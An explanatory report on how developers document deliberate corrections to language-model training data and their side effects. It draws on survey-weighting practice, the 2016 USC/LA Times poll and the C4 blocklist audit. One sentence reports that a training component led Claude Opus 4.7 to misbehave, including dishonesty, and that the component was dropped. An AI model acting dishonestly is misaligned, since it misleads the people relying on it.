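# Documenting deliberate corrections to training data and their behavioral side effects

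## Data corrections, side effects and existing forms of documentation

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns to do this from training data, which consists of a very large collection of text followed by smaller sets of examples and exercises. Developers often change this data on purpose, for example by deleting pages they consider toxic, repeating sources they consider good, or writing new examples of the conduct they want. A *data correction* is a deliberate change to what a model trains on, or to how much each part counts, made to alter the model's behavior. Corrections often alter other behavior too. A *side effect* is a change in behavior that a correction causes but that was not its purpose.

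Like AI developers, survey researchers adjust their data on purpose, and their rules for disclosing these adjustments are a useful model for what a developer should record about a correction. Most of the documentation forms that AI developers already have include questions about data processing, but they seldom call for measuring how the processing changed a model's behavior.

### How training data shape a model

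Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token which actually follows becomes more probable. The *loss* measures how poor the predictions are. In simplified form, training searches for the parameters θ that minimize a weighted average of the loss over all documents:

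L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓ(xᵢ; θ) / Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is a document, ℓ its loss, and wᵢ its weight. With no correction, every weight is 1. A model generally does well on new text that resembles text common in its training data, so developers try to include more text that resembles what they want from the model and less that resembles what they don't. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of the field on this idea.

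Side effects are also unsurprising given the formula. The same parameters have to fit every document, so changing the weights of some documents affects how the model fits the others. Documents also have many properties, so a rule that selects them by one property changes the mix of other properties in the training data.

Developers make corrections at each stage of training. *Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers draw on, held around 250 billion pages when Albalak and colleagues consulted it in 2023. Nobody can read that much, so developers mostly correct pretraining data with automatic rules. *Midtraining* continues on a smaller, selected body of data. *Post-training* then shapes an assistant, partly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and partly through reinforcement learning. In SFT, developers supply prompts paired with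 the responses the model should give. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and the algorithm reinforces those that score well. There is no fixed document to predict, so a correction changes the tasks or the scoring.

### The main kinds of correction

*Filtering* sets the weight of some training data to zero. A developer might delete every page that a toxicity classifier scores above a threshold. Filters can also cut single lines or tokens from a document.

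*Reweighting* makes some examples count more than others by scaling their loss or sampling them more often. For example, Albalak and colleagues describe a selection rule that includes each document with a probability equal to its estimated likelihood of being a Wikipedia article.

A change to the *data mixture* applies the same weight to everything in a source. For example, all books might count double while all web text keeps its original weight. *Upsampling* a source raises its share of the mixture above its natural share, which means repeating the source if its size is fixed.

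Developers can also *add targeted text*. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models on artificial strings of matched brackets before training them on any natural language.

Finally, a developer can *drop a training component*, meaning a whole block of examples or exercises. DeepLearning.AI's article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* describes a case from 2026. The AI company Anthropic had trained its model Claude Opus 4.7 with a component on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that the component had contributed to misbehavior, including dishonesty, and left it out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8.

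These kinds overlap in practice. Suppose a filter removes 8% of a corpus and the developer still trains on the same number of tokens. The remaining text then counts about 1.09 times as much as before (1 divided by 0.92), and if the removed pages came mainly from one source, the mixture has changed as well. A record that mentions only the filter would omit these changes.

### Four things a record could state

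A record of a correction could state what the developer did, why, whether it worked, and what else changed. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who removes all pages containing words from a blocklist, which removes medical research articles on anatomy along with the abuse. A record of this correction could include the blocklist, the number of pages removed, and the developer's reason, which was to reduce toxic output. It could also report how often the finished model produces toxic text, to show whether the filter worked, and any side effects, which might include changes in the model's answers to medical questions.

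A developer can record the action and the reason before training starts, but recording the results requires two trained models, one with the correction and a *comparison run* trained in the same way without it. If a filtered model produces toxic text in 2% of tests, that figure alone does not show what the filter contributed, because the rate might also have been 2% without it. The previous version of a product is a poor substitute for a comparison run, since successive versions usually differ in many respects.

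A developer can work out from a correction's purpose what to measure to see whether it worked, but has no comparable guide to where to look for side effects. A documentation entry on side effects can therefore cover only the behaviors that someone tested, and it is hard to interpret without a list of those tests.

### Chance variation between runs

A comparison run alone cannot establish that a correction caused a side effect, because even two runs on identical data produce different models. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the documents in random order. A number called the *seed* fixes these random choices. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates the variation due to initial parameter values from the variation due to data order, and also identifies fluctuations in scores between successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) within a single run.

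If σ is the standard deviation of a score across repeated runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2·σ from chance alone. Comparing averages of k runs on each side reduces this to σ·√(2/k). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the variation in loss across five runs of a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation was about 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied. With both varying, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.012, or about 0.007 between averages of three runs on each side.

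Either source alone produced nearly all of the spread. This matters for data corrections because removing documents changes the order of the training documents even if the developer keeps the same seed, so every comparison between a filtered and an unfiltered model includes some chance variation.

The spread between training runs can exceed the usual error bars. *Sampling error* is the uncertainty that comes from testing on one particular set of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts it at ±3.4 percentage points for a test of 1,000 questions. When the paper's experiments repeated one fine-tuning recipe with the same corpus, settings and number of steps but different seeds, results varied between runs by roughly twice that much. The paper describes this spread as the results "produced by doing nothing at all", and any measured effect has to be distinguishable from it.

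How much this matters depends on the measure. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a check in which a model of 1.6 billion parameters was trained three times from a checkpoint at 90% of training, with a separate set of data for the last tenth each time. The averages over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but the gaps on single tests were larger, for example 64.8 against 63.1 on a test of commonsense questions. Since the three models shared the first nine tenths of their training, full repeats would probably differ more. This variation makes side effects harder to detect, because they may well show up on one narrow test and leave the average unchanged.

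The main results of the bracket experiments rest on single runs, because the runs at 3 billion parameters alone consumed about 1.07 trillion tokens. For one important configuration, the experimenters trained three seeds on each side of the comparison. Gains on two language tests, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, were large every time. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while scores in the comparison runs spread over 1.6 points. With a single pair of runs, the experimenters could have reported either a small loss or a gain in grammar, depending on the seed.

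Some corrections select documents at random, which adds another source of variation to the results. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), redrawing the selection with different seeds moved scores with a standard deviation of at most 0.56 points, about as much as repeating the training did. The selection methods ranked the same under every redraw. Comparisons can therefore still be informative, and a large effect will show despite chance variation. But a developer who reports a small side effect, or none, needs to say how many runs the result is based on. At the largest scales, repeat runs often take too much compute, and *Signal and Noise* suggests measuring the variation between checkpoints instead.

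### What existing forms ask

The best-known form is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. The dataset version is a list of questions for a dataset's creators, including whether they preprocessed or cleaned the data (“removal of instances” is one example), whether they kept the raw data, and whether the software they used is available. A later question is whether anything about the processing “might impact future uses”. Creators can answer it by reasoning alone, and none of the questions on processing calls for test results like those on an electronic component's sheet.

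*The German Commons* (2025) describes 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. Its datasheet lists six processing steps, including a language filter, a quality filter aimed at digitization errors, and the removal of personal information. The datasheet template also includes a question about whether the processing achieved its purpose. The dataset's creators answer yes, citing the collection's size, clear licenses and reproducible method. That is a reasonable answer for a dataset, but it doesn't address how the quality filter affects a model trained on the text.

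Data statements, introduced in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018), go further in asking for reasons. Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) describe the second version in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. They ask for the keywords or other filters used and the reason for choosing each, and they recommend listing the processing as ordered steps, with software versions. One benefit they give is that readers can see how the changes "might affect system performance", so readers have to infer the effects on behavior themselves. Partnership on AI's *Data Curation* recommends that teams report the proportion of the raw data that filtering removed and document major judgment calls, such as thresholds. The proportion is useful, but it measures only the correction's size, and a filter that removes very little text can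 still remove most of what a model would have seen on some subject.

These forms can fairly be defended on the grounds that the people who assemble a dataset may never train a model on it and, as Gebru and colleagues point out, cannot anticipate every use. On this view, measured effects belong in the model's documentation. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a form for this. A model card gives test results broken down by group, with confidence intervals where possible. It also describes how the model differs from earlier versions and what steps the developers took to reduce risks. Details about the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", so basic facts about the distribution of groups are enough under the proposal.

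One of the proposal's examples shows information that neither kind of form records. Mitchell and colleagues tested a smile detector and found that it wrongly labeled older men as smiling more often than it did other groups. They suggest further training with images of older men, which would be a data correction. The card for the next version would have places for the new error rates and for differences from the old version, but no entry linking the added images to a change in the error rates, for older men or for anyone else.

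Among these forms, the recommendations of Baack and colleagues come closest to addressing side effects. They grew out of a meeting of 30 scholars and practitioners that Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI convened in June 2024. Baack and colleagues recommend that dataset builders explain the rationale for every filtering step, share the code, and state the values behind the filters, since "high-quality data" has no fixed definition. They also advise builders to consider unintended consequences, such as those in the anatomy example. Builders may label content that conflicts with the stated values instead of deleting it, which leaves the decision to whoever trains a model later. These steps can improve a filter before anyone uses it, but the recommendations on data processing do not include comparing models trained with and without the filter.

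Completed forms also vary a good deal in what they contain. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) applied 143 indicators to the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices. Hutiri and colleagues warn that a "yes" means only that the information is present, not that the dataset meets any standard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on what they disclose. Three of its 34 indicators on the resources behind a model cover the methods, purpose and techniques of data processing. The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the drop, but most companies scored in both years also declined. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, so outside the duties that California and EU law now impose,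 even a plain description of a correction is often missing.

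## How pollsters disclose weights and what weighting costs

A pollster who interviews 1,000 people almost always gets too many from some groups and too few from others, because some people are harder to reach or refuse more often. If the missing people would have answered differently, the raw percentages are *biased*, meaning they would tend to miss the true figure in the same direction if the pollster repeated the poll. Pollsters correct for this with weights, which make some respondents count more than others, much as the weights wᵢ in the training formula do for documents.

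Weighting often makes a poll less precise because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. Survey researchers have a simple formula for this loss. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) lists what pollsters should disclose about their weights.

### How pollsters calculate weights

Haziza and Beaumont explain in *Construction of Weights in Surveys* that pollsters usually start by weighting each person by the inverse of their probability of selection. Someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection gets a weight of 10,000, because that person stands for 10,000 people. Some surveys deliberately give small groups a higher chance of selection, and these weights correct the imbalance.

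Many of the selected people then don't respond. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, describe two adjustments for this. In *nonresponse weighting*, the pollster sorts the whole sample, including nonrespondents, into groups and weights each respondent by the inverse of their group's response rate. If half of the young people and three quarters of the old people respond, each young respondent gets 1.5 times the weight of an old one. *Post-stratification* uses population figures from outside the survey, such as a census. Each respondent's weight is proportional to their group's population divided by its number of respondents. A group that makes up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents gets a weight of 2.

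Post-stratification becomes difficult when the pollster wants to match many characteristics at once. Six age groups, two sexes, five racial or ethnic groups, four levels of education and nine regions make 2,160 combinations, more than the number of respondents in many polls. Some combinations will contain nobody, and others will contain a single respondent who gets a very large weight.

*Raking* avoids this by matching one characteristic at a time and repeating the process. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 350 women with a degree, 250 women without one, 150 men with a degree and 250 men without one. Half the population is female, and 40% of the population has a degree. The pollster first multiplies every woman's weight by 500/600 and every man's by 500/400. This balances the sexes, but degree holders make up 47.9% of the weighted sample. The pollster then scales the two education groups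 to 40% and 60%, which lowers the share of women to 48.3%. A second adjustment for sex leaves degree holders at 40.3%, and a few more rounds bring both characteristics to their targets. In Zhang's *Interview with Ernie Tedeschi, Economist, on Poll Re-Weighting*, Tedeschi compares the procedure to shaping a pot on a turntable.

Raking needs only the population total for each characteristic, so a pollster can take age from one government survey and voter registration from another. But combinations of characteristics can still be wrong. In the example, raking corrects the share of men and the share of people without degrees, but it does not guarantee the right share of men without degrees.

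### Kish's formula for the loss of precision

The statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard formula for what unequal weights cost. Let yᵢ be the answer of respondent i, for example 1 for a candidate's supporters and 0 for everyone else. The weighted estimate of support is

ȳ = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If the answers are independent, each has the same variance σ², and the weights are unrelated to the answers, the variance of this estimate is

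Var(ȳ) = σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)²

A simple random sample of m people with equal weights has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted respondents that would be just as precise:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The *design effect* is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Here it equals n / n_eff, or n Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², which is the mean of the squared weights divided by the square of the mean weight. The mean of the squares always equals the square of the mean plus the variance of the weights, so

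design effect = 1 + cv²

where cv, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. With equal weights cv is 0, the design effect is 1, and the poll loses nothing.

In a poll of 1,000 people, 900 might have a weight of 0.5 and 100 a weight of 5.5. The weights sum to 450 + 550 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 225 + 3,025 = 3,250. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 3,250, or about 308, and the design effect is 3.25. For a result near 50%, the 95% margin of error of a simple random sample is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. Weighting multiplies this by √3.25, giving 5.6 points. The 1,000 interviews are only as precise as a simple random sample of about 308 because a tenth of the respondents carry 55% of the weight.

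Less extreme weights reduce precision much less. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give the example of a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in another, where a survey interviews 1,000 people in each. National estimates must give respondents from the large region four times the weight of the others. The design effect is 1.36, so the 2,000 interviews give national estimates about as precise as 1,471 equally weighted interviews would. The survey's designers might accept that loss because equal samples give them equally precise figures for each region. Kalton and colleagues also tabulate the design effect for a population split evenly between two groups. It is 1.13 when one group has twice the weight of the other, 1.56 at four times, 3.03 at ten times and 5.51 at twenty times.

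### When the formula misleads

Kish's derivation assumes that the weights have nothing to do with the answers. When they do, weighting can make an estimate more precise.

Suppose half of a country's voters live in cities, where 70% support a candidate, and half live in the countryside, where 30% do. Overall support is 50%. In a simple random sample of 1,000, the number of city dwellers varies by chance, and a sample with too many of them tends to overestimate support. Post-stratifying on city and countryside removes this source of variation and leaves only the variation within each group, so the variance per person falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The margin of error falls from 3.1 to about 2.8 points. Kish's formula would give a small loss of precision for the same poll, because the weights differ slightly.

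Little and Vartivarian show that, in general, the effect of weighting depends on how well the variable that defines the weighting groups predicts who responds and how well it predicts the answer.

| | Variable is unrelated to the answer | Variable predicts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Variable is unrelated to response | No effect on bias or variance | Variance falls |
| Variable predicts response | Variance rises, bias stays the same | Bias and variance both fall |

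None of the four cases in the table shows the trade that pollsters often describe, in which weighting increases variance but reduces bias. When the variable is unrelated to the answer, weighting increases variance without reducing bias. Little and Vartivarian conclude that pollsters should look first for variables that predict the answers, and only second for variables that predict response. Nguyen and Zhang came to a similar view using Norwegian survey data.

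The error in Kish's formula can be large. In *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, Zipf and Valliant (2025) estimated total spending from a sample of 50 mental health organizations, in which those with more beds had a higher chance of selection. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 6.26, which would make the sample equivalent to a simple random sample of 8 organizations. Zipf and Valliant call this figure "completely misleading" here. Beds predict spending well, and a measure that accounts for this gives a design effect of 0.71, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 70.

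A paper in a Statistics Canada journal, *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, makes the same point about *calibration*, a family of methods that includes raking and adjusts the weights until the weighted sample matches known population totals. The paper proposes a design effect that also accounts for how the answers relate to the variables behind those totals, so that variation in the weights alone does not raise it. Its simulations drew 10,000 samples at each of three sizes from a population modeled on the tax returns of exempt organizations, and calibrated them to total assets and total revenue. Calibration cut the mean squared error by a factor of 35 to 50 for total expenses, which have a correlation of 0.99 with revenue, and by a factor of about 1.2 for total liabilities, which depend only moderately on assets and revenue. Kish's measure substantially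 overstated the design effect for both.

The relation between weights and answers differs from question to question, so one survey has many design effects. In a US health survey, Zipf and Valliant found a design effect of 2.0 for average body mass index and 20.7 for its total. Kish's formula is convenient because it needs only the weights, but it gives one number for the whole survey. That number is reasonably accurate for questions that the weighting variables do not predict, but it overstates the design effect for questions that they predict well. It also measures only variance, so a low design effect is not evidence that the weights removed any bias.

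### Trimming large weights

Pollsters can limit the loss of precision by *trimming*, or capping the largest weights. In the poll of 1,000 above, capping the weight of the 100 heavily weighted people at 3 raises the effective sample size from 308 to 500 and lowers the margin of error from 5.6 to 4.4 points. But the group then makes up 40% of the weighted sample instead of its true 55%. If 60% of this group and 40% of everyone else support a candidate, true support is 51%, but repeated polls with trimmed weights would average 48%, a bias of 3 points.

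Statisticians compare such options by the *root mean squared error*, the square root of the squared bias plus the variance. Without trimming, the poll in this example has no bias, so its total error is just its standard error (the margin of error divided by 1.96), about 2.9 points. With trimming, the total error is √(3² + 2.2²), or about 3.7 points, so trimming makes the estimate worse. If the two groups differed by 4 points instead of 20, the bias would be only 0.6 points, and trimming would reduce the total error to 2.3. The two options have equal error when the groups differ by about 12 points. In practice the choice is hard because the pollster's evidence about this difference comes largely from the same 100 people whose answers are so uncertain.

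### How much bias weighting removes

A pollster can calculate how much precision weighting loses but can seldom check how much bias it removes, because the true answer is usually unknown. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) of the Pew Research Center, a US research organization, checked this using 24 questions for which high-quality federal surveys supply benchmark answers. They studied *opt-in* samples, whose members volunteer online instead of being randomly selected.

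Three vendors each supplied more than 10,000 interviews in June and July 2016. Mercer and colleagues drew random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people from each set and weighted them by raking and by two more elaborate methods, alone and in combination. *Matching* keeps the respondents who most resemble members of a model population and discards the rest. *Propensity weighting* uses a model of how likely a person is to be in the sample. They ran every method with demographic variables alone (age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region) and again with party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian added. They repeated each procedure 1,000 times on fresh subsamples.

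Without weights, the estimates missed the benchmarks by an average of 8.4 percentage points. No procedure brought this below 6 points, so even the best removed only about 30% of the bias. The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding the political variables lowered the average bias by a further 1.4 points, whereas the elaborate methods never improved on plain raking by more than 0.3 points.

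The results behind these averages differed widely by topic. Questions about political engagement started with an average bias of 22.3 points, because people who volunteer for surveys are unusually active in politics. Demographic weighting reduced that bias by only 2.9 points. Adding the political variables increased the reduction to 11.7 points, leaving a bias of 10.6. The extra variables made little difference for questions about family and other personal characteristics, and they made estimates for personal finance slightly worse. The weights also changed estimates for questions without a benchmark. Estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, dropped from 51% to 46% when Mercer and colleagues added the political variables to raking.

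The chapter on variability in the Pew Research Center's report shows how much weighting reduces precision. With 2,000 interviews, the average margin of error was 1.3 points without weights and 1.9 points after raking on both demographic and political variables, which implies that the variance roughly doubled. Almost all of this increase came from weighting at all, whichever variables were used. Adding the political variables to the demographic ones never raised the average margin by more than 0.2 points and sometimes lowered it. To explain this, the chapter cites Little and Vartivarian's result that weighting can reduce variance when the weights predict the answers.

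Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the margin of error after raking to 0.5 points but left the average bias at 6.3 points. Part of that drop in the margin arose because subsamples of 8,000 from the same 10,000 people overlap heavily. A reader who saw only the margin of error would think the larger poll was far more accurate, when it gave nearly the same wrong answers more consistently. Knowing a poll's precision is therefore a poor substitute for knowing how the pollster recruited and weighted the sample.

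### What AAPOR requires pollsters to disclose

AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* lists what pollsters have to publish with their results. The item on weighting covers every step of the calculation, including adjustments for probability of selection, nonresponse and population totals. For each step, pollsters have to describe the variables they used and the sources of the population figures. If they did not weight the data, they have to state that explicitly, so that readers can distinguish unweighted data from undisclosed weighting.

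Under a separate item on precision, pollsters who use random samples must report the sampling error and discuss whether it accounts for the design effect. Those who use opt-in samples may report a measure of precision only if they define it and describe the statistical model behind it in detail, including how they validated its assumptions. Otherwise, they must state that they provide no such measure and explain what this means for drawing conclusions from the poll.

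The list also requires pollsters to disclose which data collection or processing tasks they gave to AI, such as interviewing, cleaning data or producing estimates, and at which steps researchers checked the output. If they do not know, they have to disclose that too. If a sample includes responses that an AI model generated in place of people, pollsters have to describe how they produced those responses, make clear that not all participants were human, and give the number of human responses.

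These rules require pollsters to disclose much more about how they weight than about the effects of weighting. AAPOR does not require them to report the design effect itself, the largest weight or the result before weighting, and its item on weighting does not mention trimming. The pollster with 100 heavily weighted respondents could meet the precision item by publishing a margin of error of 3.1 points and stating that this figure ignores the effect of weighting. A careful reader would know that the true margin was larger, but could not calculate that it was 5.6 points without the weights.

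AAPOR's Transparency Initiative also recognizes organizations that follow the rules consistently. Johnson reports in *AAPOR’s Polling Transparency Initiative Officially Launches* that the program opened on October 8, 2014 and soon had more than 40 members. According to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, applicants submit two survey reports for review, and AAPOR checks members' reports again every two years. Members must also supply further details about their methods within 30 days of a request.

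Membership certifies only that a pollster discloses its methods. AAPOR "makes no judgment" about their quality, so a member can use poor weights as long as it describes them. Johnson defends this policy by arguing that full disclosure helps readers judge quality for themselves. The policy also means that pollsters can disclose their methods without AAPOR first having to settle disputes among survey researchers, such as whether to trim weights. The weakness is that people outside the polling organization have to judge the methods, and a written description may not be enough for that.

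### The 2016 USC/Los Angeles Times poll

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the University of Southern California (USC) and the Los Angeles Times ran a daily poll and published much more about it than AAPOR's list requires. Registered users could download individual respondents' answers. The poll attracted attention because it usually showed the Republican, Donald Trump, ahead of the Democrat, Hillary Clinton, while most other polls showed Clinton ahead.

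USC Dornsife, the USC college that conducted the poll, describes a panel of around 3,000 people from randomly selected households, which grew to more than 4,500 over the campaign. Each day the pollsters invited a seventh of the panel to state the percent chance that they would vote and that they would choose each candidate. The published figure averaged the last seven days, so each panelist could count about once. The pollsters weighted the answers to match census figures and the 2012 election result, using panelists' own reports of how they had voted in 2012. They did not trim the weights.

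In October 2016 the journalist Nate Cohn reported in the New York Times that one poll panelist, a 19-year-old Black man in Illinois who supported Trump, sometimes had as much as 30 times the average weight. The panel had few young Black men and the pollsters used narrow weighting groups, so each young Black man who took part represented many others. According to Cohn, this one panelist was enough to lift Trump's support among Black voters into double digits. *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016) quotes the main passages of Cohn's article.

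His effect on the national figure follows from his share of the total weight. If 3,000 people respond and one has 30 times the average weight, he carries 30/3,000, or 1%, of the total. Suppose the other 99% divide evenly, with 45% for each candidate and 10% for others or undecided. If the man is certain to vote for Trump, the national figures become

Trump: 0.99 × 45% + 1% = 45.55%

Clinton: 0.99 × 45% = 44.55%

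Including him moves the race from a tie to a Trump lead of 1 point. At an average weight, he would have moved the margin by 0.03 points. The effect grows if fewer people respond and disappears in any week he doesn't take part, so the published lead could rise and fall by a point without anyone changing their mind. The effect is far larger within a small group. If Black panelists carried 12% of the total weight, his 1% would account for about 8 points of Trump's support among them.

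The same weight also reduces precision. If the other 2,999 people all had a weight of 1 and this one man had a weight of 30, Kish's formula would give an effective sample size of 3,029² / 3,899, or about 2,350. Including him would therefore reduce precision as much as losing about 650 ordinary respondents.

Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC center behind the poll, defended the decision not to trim the weights in a statement that Gelman reproduces. He argued that doing so could have left young people and African Americans underrepresented, and that the large weights gave an unbiased but noisier estimate for the population. He also said that leaving the man out would change the estimate of the popular vote by less than one percent, and that the published confidence bands widened whenever the man took part. The band for African Americans spanned about 30 points.

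The Los Angeles Times replied the day after Cohn's article with *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages*. The newspaper conceded that the man had a measurable effect in some weeks, often less than a point. But the panel also contained another young Black man with a large weight, who strongly supported Clinton and shifted the figures toward her when he took part. The newspaper also recalculated the results without weighting to the 2012 vote. This generally shifted them by one to two points, and in three of the 14 weeks to that point it turned a Trump lead into a Clinton lead. By the newspaper's figures, weighting to the 2012 vote therefore affected the results more than the 19-year-old did.

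The pollsters weighted to past votes because people who skip elections also tend to skip polls. They wanted non-voters from 2012 to make up 48% of the sample, their share of those eligible to vote in 2016. This method is risky because some people falsely remember voting for the winner. If some panelists who said they had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 had really voted for his Republican opponent or stayed home, the group of self-described Obama voters was too large. Scaling that group down to Obama's actual share would have left too few real Obama voters and tilted the poll toward Trump.

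Gelman, a statistician, objected to Kapteyn's defense on different grounds. He denied that the weighted estimate was unbiased, and he thought trimming or not trimming was a false choice. He recommended multilevel regression and poststratification, in which a statistical model estimates support in each small group by borrowing information from similar groups, and the pollster then combines the groups in proportion to their shares of the population. A single unusual respondent would have little influence on such a model. Commenters on Gelman's post pointed out that this method needs a separate model for each question, while one set of weights serves a whole survey.

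Outsiders could test the explanations because they had the data. Tedeschi replaced the official weights with new ones built by raking. He left out the 2012 vote and took household income from a larger and more reliable government survey. The poll then closely followed the average of other polls, and his final estimate had Clinton ahead by 1.9 points. He did not trim the weights, which suggests that the original poll did not differ from the others because its weights were untrimmed. Tedeschi told Zhang that the analysis would have been impossible if the pollsters had released only summary tables, as most do. Wang (2016), in *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll*, praised the release for the same reason but doubted that Trump had ever led.

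The final forecast had Trump winning the popular vote by 46.8% to 43.6%, but Clinton won it by 48% to 46%, so the poll's margin was wrong by about 5 points. On election day the Los Angeles Times, in *The USC/L.A. Times poll saw what other surveys missed* (2016), described the poll as apparently the only major survey to have predicted Trump's surge. Trump did win the presidency through the Electoral College, but the newspaper acknowledged three months later, in *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll ‘did a great job. Shocking...’* (2017), that the poll's error on the popular vote was larger than that of a number of other surveys.

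By then USC had a different explanation from Tedeschi's. Its researchers had drawn the sample equally across ZIP codes, and rural ZIP codes have fewer inhabitants, so rural people were overrepresented. In most elections the usual weights would have largely corrected this. But in 2016 rural voters favored Trump much more than urban voters of the same age, sex and race, so correcting for those characteristics was not enough. In Little and Vartivarian's terms, the pollsters had left out a variable that predicted both who was in the sample and how they would vote. USC Dornsife says it overlooked the possibility, since pollsters do not usually weight by rural residence. Adding that weight changed the final estimate to a 1-point Clinton lead.

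Each explanation alone accounts for most of the error, so they cannot both be fully right. Jill Darling, the survey's director, says in Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll* that making both corrections would have greatly overstated Clinton's support. Tedeschi concedes there that he may have reached the right answer by accident, and that after an election anyone can find weights that reproduce the result. The newspaper's recalculation gives some reason to doubt that past vote was the main cause. If its shift of one to two points refers to the margin, dropping that variable explains less than half of the 5 points by which Tedeschi's weights moved the final estimate, and the rest would have to come from his other changes.

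Releasing the data also raised a privacy concern. Darling told Data Skeptic that the New York Times article gave the young panelist's age, race, sex, state and voting preference, and that USC feared he would recognize himself. USC's research review board discussed this with the survey team, and the university changed its data access agreement but kept publishing its data. For the 2020 election, it adjusted the sample to match the urban and rural shares of the population, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The USC Daybreak presidential poll*.

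## Filters that removed some groups more than others: C4 and DALL·E 2

A filter can make some groups scarcer in training data if it removes more text or images of them than of others. A word list that Google researchers applied to web text in 2019 had this effect, and so did the image filters that OpenAI used for DALL·E 2, an image generator it introduced in 2022. Other researchers showed the word list's effect in 2021 by examining the removed pages. OpenAI found its own filters' effect by training comparison models, then corrected it with weights, much as pollsters do when some groups are scarce in their samples.

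### The C4 blocklist

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built to train the language model T5. They started from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and applied simple rules. For example, they dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages containing a curly bracket, which usually indicates code. They also removed every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The paper that introduced C4, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), describes this blocklist in one sentence. It gives an equally short reason, that much scraped text, including offensive language, placeholder text and code, is unlikely to help with the tasks the model has to do.

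That description is enough to repeat the filtering, at a cost of thousands of dollars in computing, but it doesn't show what the blocklist removed. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) filled this gap in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* by publishing and comparing several versions of C4.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
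| All filters (the finished C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents that had passed the other filters (30 million) but 21% of their tokens (42 billion). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Recording only the share of documents would have made the correction look about a third as large as it was when measured in tokens.

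Dodge and colleagues used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 of these documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. This is partly because the list was made to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. An unnecessary omission does little harm there, but in C4 one listed word was enough to remove a whole page.

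The audit also examined mentions of 22 identity terms and found that the list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, more than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed pages in the sample did contain the kind of content the list was meant to catch. But the sample is small, and even with 50 pages for each word, the margin of error on the 36% would be about 13 points.

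The differences between dialects were larger. The audit used a statistical model that estimates how likely a text is to be in each of several varieties of English. Other researchers had built the model from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. One likely reason is that the list includes slurs that some Black speakers use among themselves without hostility.

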